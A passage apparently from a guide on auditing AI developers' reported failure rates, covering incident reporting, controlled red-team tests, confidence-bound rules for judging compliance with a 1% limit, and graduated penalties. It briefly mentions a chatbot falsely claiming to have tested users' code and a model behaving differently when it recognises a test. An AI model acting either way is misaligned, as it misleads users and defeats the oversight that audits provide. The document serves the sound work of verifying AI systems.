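These limits are a good reason to spend some or all of the money elsewhere. In the same 550 hours, investigators could spend 20 hours on each of 27 serious incidents. They could find out why the model failed, whether the safeguards worked and what happened to the people involved, none of which a rate reveals. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes the researcher Deborah Raji's idea for a national incident reporting system that would help decide which AI systems to audit first.

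Controlled tests also spare testers from waiting for a rare request. If one user in 10 million asks for help making a virus more dangerous, a random sample will almost certainly miss the conversation. Testers can make 1,000 such requests, and if the model refuses them all, its failure rate on that kind of request is probably below 0.3%. The model might still behave differently if it recognises the test.

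Incident reporting and controlled tests should come first for preventing catastrophes. Random re-review is more useful for common failures that users don't notice. For example, a user may never find out that a chatbot falsely claimed to have tested their code, so an incident system would receive few reports even if this happened often.

### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose the developer has promised that no more than 1% of its conversations will contain such false claims. The corrected rate is 1.07%, with an interval of 0.9% to 1.3%, which includes the 1% limit, so different decision rules could lead to different conclusions about whether the developer kept its promise.

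| Rule | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Is the corrected rate above 1%? | The developer broke its promise |
| Lower confidence bound | Is the whole interval above 1%? | The evidence doesn't prove a breach |
| Upper confidence bound | Is the whole interval below 1%? | The evidence doesn't prove compliance |

The point-estimate rule gives a clear answer, but a developer whose true rate was exactly 1% would fail about half the time. The two confidence-bound rules allow for uncertainty in close results, and differ in who has the burden of proof.

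The two rules also create opposite incentives over sample size. Under the lower-bound rule, a developer with a high rate benefits from a small sample. If its true rate were 1.2%, the example's sample would prove a breach roughly six times in ten, but a sample a quarter of the size would do so only about one time in five. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer with a low rate benefits from a large sample. If its true rate were 0.8%, the same sample would prove compliance about six times in ten, or 99 times in 100 if it were four times larger.

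Under a reasonable policy, a regulator would impose a penalty only if the lower bound were above the limit, and a developer could advertise that it met the limit only if the upper bound were below it. If the limit fell between the bounds, the result would be unresolved, and the next review would use a larger sample. To resolve a result as close to the limit as 1.07%, the developer and the verifier would need between six and seven times as many cases as in the example.

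Both sides should agree on a minimum precision before drawing the sample, such as a standard error of no more than 0.1 percentage points. Otherwise the developer could escape a penalty by arguing for a small sample. The lack of such a minimum was one reason an appeals board cancelled the Medicaid penalties in 1992.

A penalty that rises gradually would reduce the effect of luck near the limit. A developer might pay, say, $1 million for every 0.1 points by which its corrected rate exceeds 1%. The developer in the example would then owe $700,000, and a slightly different sample would change the bill only slightly. But as in Medicaid, good and bad luck wouldn't cancel out, so a developer with a true rate of exactly 1% would still pay about $370,000 per review on average. Charging only for the amount by which the lower bound exceeds the limit would remove most of that cost, though some developers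 with rates above the limit would then pay nothing.

A regulator that checks many limits at once also needs a stricter rule. If a developer's true rates were exactly at the limit in 20 categories, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one lower bound was above the limit. The regulator could use wider intervals or require a second review before imposing a penalty.

Although the verifier can't tell whether the true rate is above 1%, it can conclude that the developer's grader undercounts false claims. The corrected rate is 0.27 percentage points above the reported 0.80%, about three times the standard error of that difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should have to correct the published figure and fix the grader.
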